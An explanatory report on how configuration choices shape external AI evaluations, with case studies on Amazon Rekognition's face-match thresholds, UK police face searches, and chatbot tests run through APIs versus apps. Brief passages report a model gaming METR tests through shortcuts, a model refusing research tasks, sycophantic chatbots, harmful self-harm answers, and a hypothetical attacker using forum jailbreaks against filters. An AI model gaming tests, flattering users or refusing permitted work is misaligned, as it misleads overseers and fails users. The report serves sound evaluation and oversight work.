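# Which settings external AI evaluations should use: the developer's recommendations or those of a realistic misuser

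## What an evaluation's settings are and who chooses them

In a third-party evaluation, someone other than the developer tests an AI system. The evaluator may be a government institute, a university group, a non-profit or a newspaper, and may want to know what the system can do, how often it fails, or whether it will help someone do harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation that runs it. It reserves "audit" for a deeper inspection with access to a company's confidential information. Most outside assessors lack this access and work from public documents and the products on sale.

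A model's name is not enough to identify what an evaluator tested. In October 2024 the developer Anthropic released a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that it correctly answered 65% of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs such tests independently, got 55%, give or take three points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to settings but could not say which ones, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature.

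A configuration is everything the evaluator or anyone else fixes when a system is tested. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as the exact tested system and conditions "beyond the model name". The evaluator chooses some parts of a configuration, the developer chooses others, and a company in between sometimes changes a part without telling either of them.

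### The parts of a configuration

The first setting is the model version, which can change even when the name an evaluator uses for it stays the same. On May 19, 2026, Google pointed the name "gemini-flash-latest" at a newly released model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to a copy of its changelog at Tech Dev Notes (2026). An evaluator who ran the same script the day before and the day after would have tested two different models. A score listed under one model's name can also partly reflect another model's work. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published research, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 sometimes refuses a task. The testing software then passes the task to Opus 5, whose work determines the score. The researchers report the refusals separately, so a careful reader can see that this happened.

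The access route is another setting. People use a model through a consumer app, through an API (the interface that programmers use), or by downloading its parameters and running it themselves. The app adds things that the API leaves out. Claude's apps start every conversation with a system prompt (a block of standing instructions), and Anthropic's *System prompts* says that updates to it do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Other chats use unpublished versions, so an outsider cannot reproduce the setup of those chats exactly.

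Resellers can also affect which settings a model runs with. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to many companies' models through one interface, ignored its own reasoning-effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models. A tester could have asked for high effort, got something else, and reported "high" in good faith. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies, and every model's scores varied with the host. Part of that variation came from timeouts and cut-off answers, which Epoch AI counted as failures in this experiment but normally would not. Epoch AI also relays a report from the developer MiniMax that scores on one agent test differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own interface and the generic one that much testing software uses.

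On the API, the system prompt is a separate setting that the caller can write or leave blank. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries for running GPQA Diamond. One sends no system prompt. Another sends "You are a helpful assistant." to some models, a long set of instructions to two Claude models, and nothing to models that reason before answering.

#### Temperature and reasoning effort

Decoding settings govern how a model picks its next word. (Strictly the next token, which may be a piece of a word.) The model gives each candidate i a score z_i, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

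p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

T is the temperature. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) gives its normal value as 1. Suppose three words could follow "The sky is": "blue" with a score of 2, "grey" with 1 and "falling" with 0. At T = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At T = 0.5, dividing by T doubles each score, so the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the probabilities become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the highest-scoring word, and higher ones spread it more evenly, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains. At T = 0, the formula would divide by zero, so software picks the highest-scoring word instead.

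Temperature affects whether an evaluator sees rare outputs. An evaluator who draws the next word 20 times has an 85% chance of seeing "falling" at least once at T = 1, but a 27% chance at T = 0.5. If "falling" stood for a dangerous answer, the test at T = 0.5 would probably miss it.

The libraries that Epoch AI compared use default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 for the same benchmark. But when Epoch AI varied both prompt and temperature on one open model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for 198 questions.

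On many of the newest commercial models, evaluators can no longer choose the temperature because the developer has taken the setting away. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove temperature from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra always uses reasoning. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a request that sets a temperature can fail with an error, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts the request but ignores the value, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. This seems worse for evaluators than an error, since a report can then state a temperature that never took effect.

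Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before and while it answers, has replaced it as the setting to watch. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the default effort as "medium", down from "high" in Claude Opus 5. An evaluator who compares the two models at their defaults is therefore also comparing two effort levels. Setting both to "medium" only partly fixes this, because Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level.

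#### Harness, budget and attempts

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and retries. Epoch AI rates it the most influential choice in the setup for tests in which the model acts over many steps. On a popular set of programming tasks, switching only the harness changed results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build climate models, lists each system's access route and harness, including the harness's release number ("Claude Code 2.1.223"). When the researchers used OpenRouter, they used a single hosting company and allowed no substitute.

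The token budget caps how much text the model may read and write on a task. If the cap is too low, a model can fail tasks it is able to do. The open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA Diamond properly, and Epoch AI had to drop hosts with lower limits.

The number of attempts can matter as much as any of the settings above. A model that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. The right figure is 88% if the user can tell a success from a failure and can tolerate the failures, and 10% otherwise. At a hypothetical price of $5 a try, one success costs $50 on average. Someone breaking into computer networks might consider that cheap, but a hospital treating a single patient could not use a model that fails nine times in ten.

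#### Safeguards, thresholds and scoring

Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters, monitors and account bans that a developer uses to limit harmful use. They change between versions (Opus 5.5 has a biology filter as well as the cybersecurity one), and access may depend on the customer. For example, Anthropic offers the capabilities of Claude Fable 5.2 under a second name, Claude Mythos 5.2, only to organisations it has verified.

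The last settings are the rules that turn outputs into results. Some systems, such as content filters, give each case a score, and a confidence threshold decides which scores count as a match or a violation. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Results can also depend on human judgment. The non-profit METR estimates how long a task, in human working time, an AI agent can complete. OpenAI reports that METR's first-pass estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, and that it fell to about 6 when reviewers of the same runs rejected successes the model had obtained by exploiting shortcuts in the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used three scoring rules for a test scenario that could branch into several conversations: whether the behaviour occurred in the last branch, whether it occurred in any branch, and in what share of branches it occurred.

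### Four choices of settings

A developer who tells an evaluator "you used the wrong settings" could mean several things, because "the right settings" can refer to any of four different choices.

Default settings are what a user gets without changing anything. Developer-recommended settings are what the documentation advises for a given use. The two are sometimes the same. Google, for example, strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse answers. But recommendations often differ from the default for particular tasks. In 2024 DeepSeek set a default temperature of 1.0 on its general chat model but recommended 0.0 for programming and mathematics. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives "medium" as the default thinking level and describes "high" as best for mathematics and difficult multi-step work. An evaluator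 who tests Gemini 3.8 Flash on hard mathematics at the default has tested what most users will get, but Google could fairly object that its guide describes "high" as best for that work.

Realistic misuse settings are those that a specified kind of attacker could use and plausibly would. The phrase is meaningless until someone specifies the attacker's skill, budget and patience. Misuse settings can be less powerful than the recommended ones, though people tend to assume they are more powerful. A criminal group with its own programmers may get more out of a model than the recommended settings allow, but a teenager who spends one evening on the free app without a harness gets less than a customer who has read the developer's documentation.

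Evaluators can use the strongest setup anyone can build, even if no attacker could reproduce it. For example, evaluators working with a developer can have filters switched off that no outsider could switch off. A July 2026 cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, combined this approach with features of a realistic attacker's setup. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute gave the models live internet access to bring conditions closer to a real attacker's, and disabled the cybersecurity filters to measure underlying capability. Disabling the filters made the test less realistic, unless the attacker has a way around them.

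Developers influence these choices even when the evaluator is independent. OpenAI describes the outside work it supports as open-ended testing in which teams apply their own methods, but it also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own harness. The request seems reasonable, since customers use Codex and testing through a bare interface would understate the model's capabilities. However, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures rather than validate ones the company has picked, and a Codex baseline allows that only if the evaluator also runs other tests.

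### Four kinds of claim

The right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. The main recommendation of OpenAI's playbook is that reports should state this claim, and the playbook distinguishes three kinds.

A capability claim is about what a model can do, so one genuine success is enough to prove it. A model that fails might still succeed with a different harness or budget, so capability tests call for strong elicitation, meaning real effort to draw out the model's best performance. A weak setup can leave an elicitation gap between the measured score and what a determined user would get.

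One reliable bypass disproves a claim that safeguards hold, but a hundred failed attacks don't show that a better attacker would fail. The test therefore has to match a stated adversary. OpenAI warns that testing with simple prompts supports only a narrow claim about resistance to such prompts, and that too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

To say that one system outperforms another, an evaluator needs to hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and usually the harness too. Epoch AI considers a standardised harness good enough for ranking models, but says evaluators need leading products such as Claude Code to find the limit of what models can do. These two aims conflict because a shared harness that suits one model can hold back another.

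The fourth kind of claim, about how the product behaves in ordinary use, is what most newspaper readers have in mind. Supporting it requires default settings, the requests that people actually make, and a count of how often things go wrong. Stress tests do not provide that count. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude 4 models alongside its own in deliberately difficult situations, it cautioned that the results were not directly representative of misbehaviour in the real world. In the UK AISI case study, researchers found that the standard version of their testing tool often produced unrealistic conversations, so they wrote a detailed system prompt and a set of tools to imitate Claude Code working as a research assistant inside Anthropic. This made the test more lifelike, but a simulation cannot show how often a situation comes up in ordinary use.

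### One model, four scores

In this invented example, a company sells a model called Heron. An evaluator runs the same version of Heron on 100 tasks under each of four configurations. Each task is to break into a practice computer, and a task counts as done if any attempt succeeds.

| Configuration | Tasks done | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app, nothing changed, one plain request per task | 3 | What does the app give a customer who simply asks? |
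| API set up as the company's guide for verified security firms advises: high effort, the company's harness, a relaxed cyber filter, one attempt | 34 | What does such a firm get by following the guide? |
| API account in a false name, all filters on, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around refusals) copied from a forum, a free harness, $200 per task, five attempts | 21 | How much can this particular criminal get past the safeguards? |
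| Filters off by agreement with the company, a custom harness, 100 million tokens per attempt, 20 attempts | 68 | How much can the model do when testers push it as hard as they can? |

All four scores are correct. If the evaluator published only the 68 and a newspaper wrote that the Heron app can break into two computers out of three, the company would be right to object, because the app's score is 3. But the company shouldn't cite the 3 to reassure someone worried about criminals. That person should look at the 21, and perhaps also at the 68 if there is reason to expect better jailbreaks or theft of the model. None of the four scores shows whether Heron is better than a rival, because the evaluator would have to test both models with the same setup to find out.

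Heron's safeguards may account for only part of the drop from 68 break-ins to 21, because the criminal also had a worse harness, less money and fewer attempts. To measure the safeguards' effect, the evaluator would have to run the criminal's setup again with only the filters and refusals removed.

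## Amazon's face recognition and the confidence threshold

In July 2018 Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil-rights organisation, began a public argument about one setting of Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon had announced in December 2016. A customer loads in a set of photos, such as a county's mugshots, and then submits a photo of someone to identify. Rekognition compares that face with the stored ones, gives each a similarity score of up to 100%, and returns the faces that score at or above a confidence threshold. Customers could choose the threshold, and the default was 80%.

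### Twenty-eight members of Congress

In a test that cost $12.33, the ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into Rekognition, left the match settings at their defaults, and searched for all 535 members of Congress. Snow (2018) reported on July 26 in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the software matched 28 of them with somebody else's arrest photo. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

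Amazon replied the same day. A spokesperson quoted in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) said an 80% confidence threshold was acceptable for photos of "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, and that Amazon guided police customers to use at least 95%.

Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, wrote "we continue to recommend" a threshold of at least 99% for police, although a colleague had said 95% the day before. Wood, a general manager at Amazon's cloud division, added that police almost always use Rekognition to narrow the field for human reviewers. Amazon had also run its own version of the ACLU's experiment, searching for the members of Congress among about 850,000 faces, more than 30 times as many as the ACLU had used. With the threshold at 99%, it got no misidentifications.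 Wood also suggested that the ACLU's set of arrest photos might have skewed its results. Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* points out that Amazon gave no assurance that its customers would avoid the same mistake.

The ACLU answered that Amazon itself had chosen the 80% threshold. Rekognition had one default for all customers, and Amazon made no effort to ask what they wanted to use it for. Amazon's website also showed an 80% threshold for "Face-Based User Verification", which identifies people rather than objects such as hot dogs. After Amazon raised its recommended figure to 99%, ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* cited a guide to searching arrest photos that Amazon had published with an Oregon sheriff's office in June 2017, which used a threshold of 85%.

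### What the sheriff's office did

The guide, *Using Amazon Rekognition to Identify Persons of Interest for Law Enforcement* (Adzima, 2017), was a guest post on Amazon's blog. It explained how the Washington County Sheriff's Office had loaded 300,000 mugshots into Rekognition and built a website and a phone app to search them. The app's sample code sets the threshold to 0.85. The ACLU read this as 85%, but the scale runs to 100, so it may have meant 0.85%, which would let nearly every match through. The website's code sets no threshold, so it presumably used the default of 80%. Both request the five most similar faces.

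Before giving the tool to officers, the office tried it on 20 photos of people whose identity only a detective knew. For each photo, staff picked the result that seemed to fit best, and they were right 75% of the time. In one later successful search, a photo from a hardware store's self-checkout camera returned four hits that scored above 80%. Staff thought one of the four men looked familiar, and a detective then found a Facebook picture of him in the same hoodie as the thief.

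In 2019 the office, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reported that the system, which Amazon had worked with the office to develop, showed officers the five closest faces however low they scored. The office said that it had always treated these results as leads rather than matches, and that its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone.

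An Amazon spokesperson told Gizmodo that police who ignored the 99% threshold were not using Rekognition irresponsibly, and POGO quotes another who spoke well of officers "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". Amazon's documentation did allow lower thresholds for some work, such as finding missing persons, but a source who knew the Oregon system told Gizmodo that officers used it in cases from theft to homicide. Amazon wouldn't say whether it tracked which thresholds its customers used. It later published guidelines that again told police always to use 99% when identifying people.

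The ACLU said that its test mirrored what the sheriff's office was doing. If the office really showed five faces regardless of score, the test produced fewer wrong faces than the office's settings would have. A search for each of the 535 members would have returned 2,675 faces, all of them wrong unless a member happened to be in the database. But the ACLU counted every face above 80% as a false match, while the office would have called it a lead and had someone check it. NIST (2021), the US standards agency, separates these two uses in its own face recognition tests, with a threshold of zero for "investigation" and a threshold above zero for "identification". Amazon defended Rekognition as an identification tool, but its best-known police customer used it for investigation.

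### A second dispute over the wrong settings

Amazon made much the same complaint in January 2019 about a study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto and Joy Buolamwini of MIT, which tested how well commercial products label the gender of a face. Rekognition mistook darker-skinned women for men 31% of the time and lighter-skinned women 7% of the time, and made no errors on lighter-skinned men, according to Campus Safety's *Is Amazon’s Face-Detection Service Racially Biased?*. The three companies in an earlier study by Buolamwini had all improved a good deal by then, as Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reports.

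In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Wood objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version, hadn't disclosed their confidence threshold, and had tested the wrong feature. They had tested gender labelling, which is facial analysis. Facial recognition, such as matching a face to a mugshot, relies on different technology and training data.

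The objection about the feature is a good one, because a 31% error rate at labelling gender doesn't measure how often Rekognition would match a woman to a stranger's mugshot. Buolamwini replied, in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, that every system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that police can use gender labels to narrow a search. Both points are reasons to care about gender labelling, but the study still didn't test matching.

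Amazon's complaint about the threshold is weaker because the 99% it recommended to police was for matching faces, not labeling gender. Amazon also reported its own gender test on more than 12,000 images, in which it found no significant difference in accuracy across six ethnic groups. Its post gives neither the threshold nor the error rates for that test, even though Amazon was faulting others for not stating their threshold.

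The outdated version lacked significant improvements that Amazon had made in November 2018, and a customer choosing a product in 2019 would want to know about them. Buolamwini answered that some customers stay on older versions and asked how many had moved to the new one. She also cited NIST research showing that people who use facial analysis often keep the default settings.

### False matches and missed matches

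In a face search, a higher threshold means fewer false matches, where the system returns the wrong person, but more missed matches, where it fails to return the right person even though they are in the database.

Suppose officers are looking for two men. They have arrested the first before, and his old mugshot scores 96%. They have never arrested the second, but the mugshot of an innocent stranger who looks like him scores 97%. A threshold of 95% returns both mugshots, 96.5% returns only the stranger's, and 99% returns neither. No threshold returns the right man without the stranger, so the officers have to decide whether they would rather miss the right man or match an innocent one.

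The score of 96% is realistic. A slide from the Washington County office, which the ACLU obtained through a records request, shows a correct identification that scored 96.03%. The system would have returned that match at Amazon's 95% threshold but not at its 99% threshold.

A similarity score is not the probability that two photos show the same person, although Route Fifty (2017) described the Oregon system as identifying suspects with "no less than 80 percent accuracy". The ACLU's 28 false matches all scored at least 80%. The probability that a match is correct depends partly on whether the person is in the database, which can't be determined from the score. Scales also differ between products. The UK's National Physical Laboratory found problems with one algorithm at a threshold of 0.8 and none with another at thresholds between 3052 and 3981, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric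 bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

### What Amazon's rerun showed

We can estimate how much difference Amazon's settings made. NIST measures false matches in two ways. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one face at or above the threshold. In the ACLU's test, this was 28 out of 535, or 5.2%. The false match rate is the chance that a single comparison between two different people reaches the threshold.

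Call this chance p. A member of Congress escapes a false match only if all 25,000 comparisons fall below the threshold. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of that is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 25,000 times. In the test, 507 of the 535 members escaped, so:

(1 − p)^25,000 = 507/535 ≈ 0.948

p ≈ 0.00000215

That is about 2.15 false matches per million comparisons, but a search of a big database makes a great many comparisons. Amazon's database of 850,000 faces is 34 times the size of the ACLU's. At the ACLU's error rate, the chance that a member would have no false match in Amazon's database is 0.948 to the power of 34, or about 0.16. About 84% of the members, or roughly 450 people, would therefore have had at least one.

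The comparisons aren't independent because some faces resemble many others, so the false matches would probably cluster on fewer members than this. Amazon still had good reason to expect more false matches from a database 34 times as large, but it got none.

Amazon had changed the photos as well as the threshold, so its result alone can't prove that the threshold made the difference. The consumer-research site Comparitech later ran a test closer to the ACLU's. It searched for 1,959 US and UK politicians in four sets of 25,000 arrest photos and got no incorrect matches at 95%. This is good evidence for Amazon's argument and suggests that even the threshold from Amazon's first reply would have removed all or nearly all of the ACLU's 28 matches. Comparitech's test also supported the ACLU's finding on race, since six of the 12 politicians whom Rekognition misidentified at 90% or above were not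 white.

Finding no false matches does not rule out a low error rate. If one search in 180 produced a false match, Amazon would still have had about a 5% chance of seeing none in 535 searches. Official portraits of politicians are also better than most of the photos police work with.

The more serious gap is that Amazon reported nothing about missed matches. The people it searched for were presumably not in the database, so a threshold of 100%, or a broken program that never returned a face, would have done just as well. The ACLU's test had the same gap, but only Amazon was recommending a threshold. It was telling police to use 99%, and they would want to know how many suspects they would miss at that setting. Either side could easily have measured this by adding an old photo of each member of Congress to the database and counting how often Rekognition found it.

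Researchers at the University of Cambridge measured both kinds of error when they tested the live face recognition cameras of Essex police, in England, by having 188 actors walk past them. False matches were extremely rare, but the system identified only about half of the people on the watchlist, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Someone who saw only the false match rate would think the system was close to perfect.

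### The UK police raise their threshold, then lower it

British police briefly tried a higher threshold in real investigations. Officers use the Police National Database to compare photos of unknown people with about 19 million custody photos. In September 2024 the National Physical Laboratory told police chiefs that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people, and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month, as Wilding and Boffey revealed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

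The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Police run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's later report, so about 10,500 fewer searches a month would have returned a possible match.

This figure can't show that the higher threshold was a mistake, though the detectives' unhappiness is understandable. It counts right and wrong suggestions alike, so a system that returned a random face for every search would score 100%. To judge the decision, the police would have needed to know how many of the lost results pointed to the right person. If most of them did, the higher threshold made the police miss real suspects, but if hardly any did, it saved detectives work and spared innocent people.

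The Home Office reports that, at the setting police use, the algorithm returns the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. Amazon's rerun lacked this figure, which is a strong point in favour of the police's setting. But the Home Office summary gives no matching figure for the higher threshold, so readers cannot tell how much police gained by returning to the lower one. The summary describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". Wilding and Boffey report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell them which threshold was in use, so outsiders could not repeat the test at that setting.

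Cognitec, which makes the algorithm, raised an objection similar to Amazon's. It told Biometric Update that versions later than the one tested, 5.5, were more accurate and much less biased. But the laboratory tested 5.5 because the police were using it, and later improvements don't affect police searches until the police install them.

Both Amazon and the Home Office rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. The Home Office's rules require a trained user and then an investigator to check every possible match and to look for other evidence. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some investigators did not know the results were only leads, and that in a small number of cases officers relied on them too heavily, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Forces had reported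 no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to face recognition in the United States by March 2026. Human review is thus another recommended setting that some users ignore, and a test that assumes the review happens will make the system look safer than it is.

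The number of results has not fallen. UK police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software.

### When users ignore the recommendation

Amazon's recommended 99% threshold was the right setting for testing what happens when police follow Amazon's advice. Amazon's rerun would have been useful to a police force that planned to enforce that threshold, and more useful if Amazon had counted missed matches. But the ACLU was asking whether police should have this product at all. The settings police actually use matter more for that question, and the only police customer whose settings anyone could check did not use 99%.

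A developer has a better case for being evaluated at its recommended settings if it can show that they affect what users do. Amazon's case was poor because its advice changed overnight, it had helped its own customer build a system that did not follow the advice, and it did not mind when this became public. It could have made 99% the default for police accounts, or asked new customers what they intended to search for. If it had done either and the ACLU had deliberately lowered the threshold to 80%, Amazon's complaint would have been fair.

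The ACLU should still have reported more than the default. Readers could not tell whether the false matches would disappear with a small change of settings or persist whatever settings the police chose, and these problems call for different remedies. The ACLU could have found out without rerunning the test, because Rekognition returns a similarity score with every match. It only had to count how many of the 28 false matches scored above 95% and how many above 99%.

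Wood thought that governments might reasonably set the threshold for police. The UK government announced plans for a law on police face recognition, and for an independent body with powers to enforce standards, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). If that body set a threshold and checked that forces kept to it, evaluators could test at that threshold and be confident that police used it. By contrast, evaluators who relied on the police chiefs' order of 2024 would have been testing the wrong setting within about a month.

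## Chatbots tested through the programmers' interface instead of the app

Amazon and the ACLU argued about a numerical setting that any customer could change. Chatbot developers more often object that the evaluator sent questions through the API, while the public uses an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In 96% of those studies, the researchers relied mainly on APIs.

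### Election questions in 2024

In January 2024 more than 40 election officials and AI experts met at Columbia University to grade five models' answers to questions voters might ask. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, organised the test. Their software sent each question to GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 and Mixtral at the same time, and teams of two to six people voted on the answers. Majorities judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate, 40% harmful and 38% incomplete, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows. None of the five models gave the correct answer that Texas bars voters from wearing a MAGA hat at the polls.

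All the answers came through APIs, and three of the models were accessed through another company's servers. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* explains that some long answers were cut off at the model's output limit and that graders saw the cut-off versions. Someone using an app could probably have asked for the rest, so the setup may account for some of the 38%.

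A Meta spokesperson said using APIs made the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers, and the public would use Meta AI, the company's chatbot. Meta had put the same questions to Meta AI, and most answers directed users to state election authorities. Google, which had promised in December to restrict election questions in its chatbot, also said its API might perform differently. Anthropic said its new pop-up directing voters to an outside website would not appear through the API.

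Proof News had acknowledged in its article that the apps might do better or worse. In March it put six of the questions to the free versions of four chatbots and reported the results in *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Meta AI answered every question with a link to a federal government website, and Gemini suggested a Google search each time. These answers told voters little, but none of them was wrong. On these questions, Meta and Google were right that their apps behaved differently.

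OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised that their chatbots would send voters to a particular website, but in the same retest neither chatbot did so in any of its six answers. Anthropic blamed "a couple of bugs". Both chatbots gave some better answers than the APIs had in January, and both now got the Texas question right, but the improvement can't be credited to the apps because the models had changed too. ChatGPT was running GPT-3.5 rather than GPT-4, and Claude had moved from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Sonnet. Proof News had also sent the companies these questions a month earlier, which gave them time to fix the answers.

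### GPT-5 and the 120 prompts

On October 14, 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 was more dangerous than the older GPT-4o. It sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs, and counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue the conversation 99% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Quinn doesn't give the rule for calling an answer harmful, which matters because GPT-5 often put a warning next to the dangerous details, and graders could reasonably disagree about such answers.

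A gap of 11 answers is not strong evidence that GPT-5 is worse. The two models' combined rate of harmful answers was 115 out of 240, or about 48%. If both models had that rate and the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.48 × 0.52 × 2/120) ≈ 0.064

Chance would produce a gap at least as wide as the observed 9.2 percentage points about one time in six. Because both models got the same prompts, comparing their answers prompt by prompt could be more decisive. If GPT-5 failed on 11 prompts that GPT-4o handled safely, and the reverse never happened, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between 99% and 9% is far too wide to be due to chance, but a system prompt can change how a chatbot ends its answers, so that result seems especially likely to differ in the app.

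According to Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, OpenAI replied that CCDH had used the API, which lacks ChatGPT's extra safeguards, and that OpenAI had since updated the product. The first point was fair, since CCDH had made a claim about ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarises CCDH's statement as about GPT-5 "when integrated into ChatGPT". Booth's Guardian article, *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (2025), also refers to "the latest version of ChatGPT".

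The app and the API may not have served the same model. In ChatGPT, a router chose between a fast model and a slower "thinking" model, and smaller versions took over when a user reached a usage limit. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the API gave direct access to the thinking models. OpenAI also offered a separate API model, gpt-5-chat-latest, for evaluating ChatGPT's behavior. A tester who asked for "GPT-5" could have got a thinking model or the chat model, so the figure of 63 is hard to interpret without the exact model name.

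ChatGPT had extra safeguards, but they may not have made a large difference. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 in October 2025 with 100 sensitive questions and statements, through both ChatGPT and the API. An AI judge classified 18% of ChatGPT's answers as moderated, compared with 13% of the API's. If the app had caught an extra 5% of CCDH's prompts, ChatGPT would still have given about 57 harmful answers. This estimate is rough because OpenAI may filter self-harm more strictly than the religious and political topics that made up much of the test, and the human graders often disagreed with the AI judge.

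### Two months changed more than the route did

OpenAI's second point, about the update, may have been the stronger one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to October 3, eleven days before CCDH published. OpenAI says the update led to 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards for users in distress.

Some independent evidence fits this. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user drawn to delusions or conspiracy theories. It held 14 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o in the app and another 14 through the API, then the same number with GPT-5 by each route. Research assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded every reply. The GPT-5 API tests used gpt-5-chat-latest. Kirgis and colleagues compared the results of these tests, run in early October, with results another project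 had obtained in August from the same starting prompts. In August, bad behaviours such as reinforcing delusions outweighed good ones such as pushing back by about ten to one. By October, the good behaviours outweighed the bad by a similar margin.

The gap between the app and the API in October was much smaller than this, and GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app. GPT-4o, however, showed bad behaviour that was nearly twice as intense through the API, and referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app.

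In the app, GPT-4o's bad behaviour was three times as intense as GPT-5's, the opposite of CCDH's ranking. This suggests that CCDH's ranking of the two models might not have held for ChatGPT in mid-October. It doesn't refute CCDH, because delusions are a different subject from self-harm and the conversations took place after the update.

OpenAI can't use an update to excuse the answers people got before it. GPT-5 launched in August, so its users had the earlier version for about two months. If CCDH had tested ChatGPT in September and dated the results, OpenAI could fairly have asked it to mention the update, but the results would still have been valid.

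### The app can be worse than the API

An app adds a system prompt, filters, memory of earlier chats and often web search to a model. The developer can add any of these without telling users. An API test may miss these layers, so it can make the app look better or worse than it is. Developers tend to describe the layers as protection, but only some of them are.

Klem and Peters tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek with accounts of personal quarrels from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was at fault. In one test, they presented the same quarrel from each side in separate conversations and asked the model whether the user was in the wrong. They counted a model as sycophantic if it cleared both users. The apps were generally more sycophantic than the APIs across this and three related measures, but on the two-sided test DeepSeek cleared both users less often in the app (43% of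 the time) than through the API (82%).

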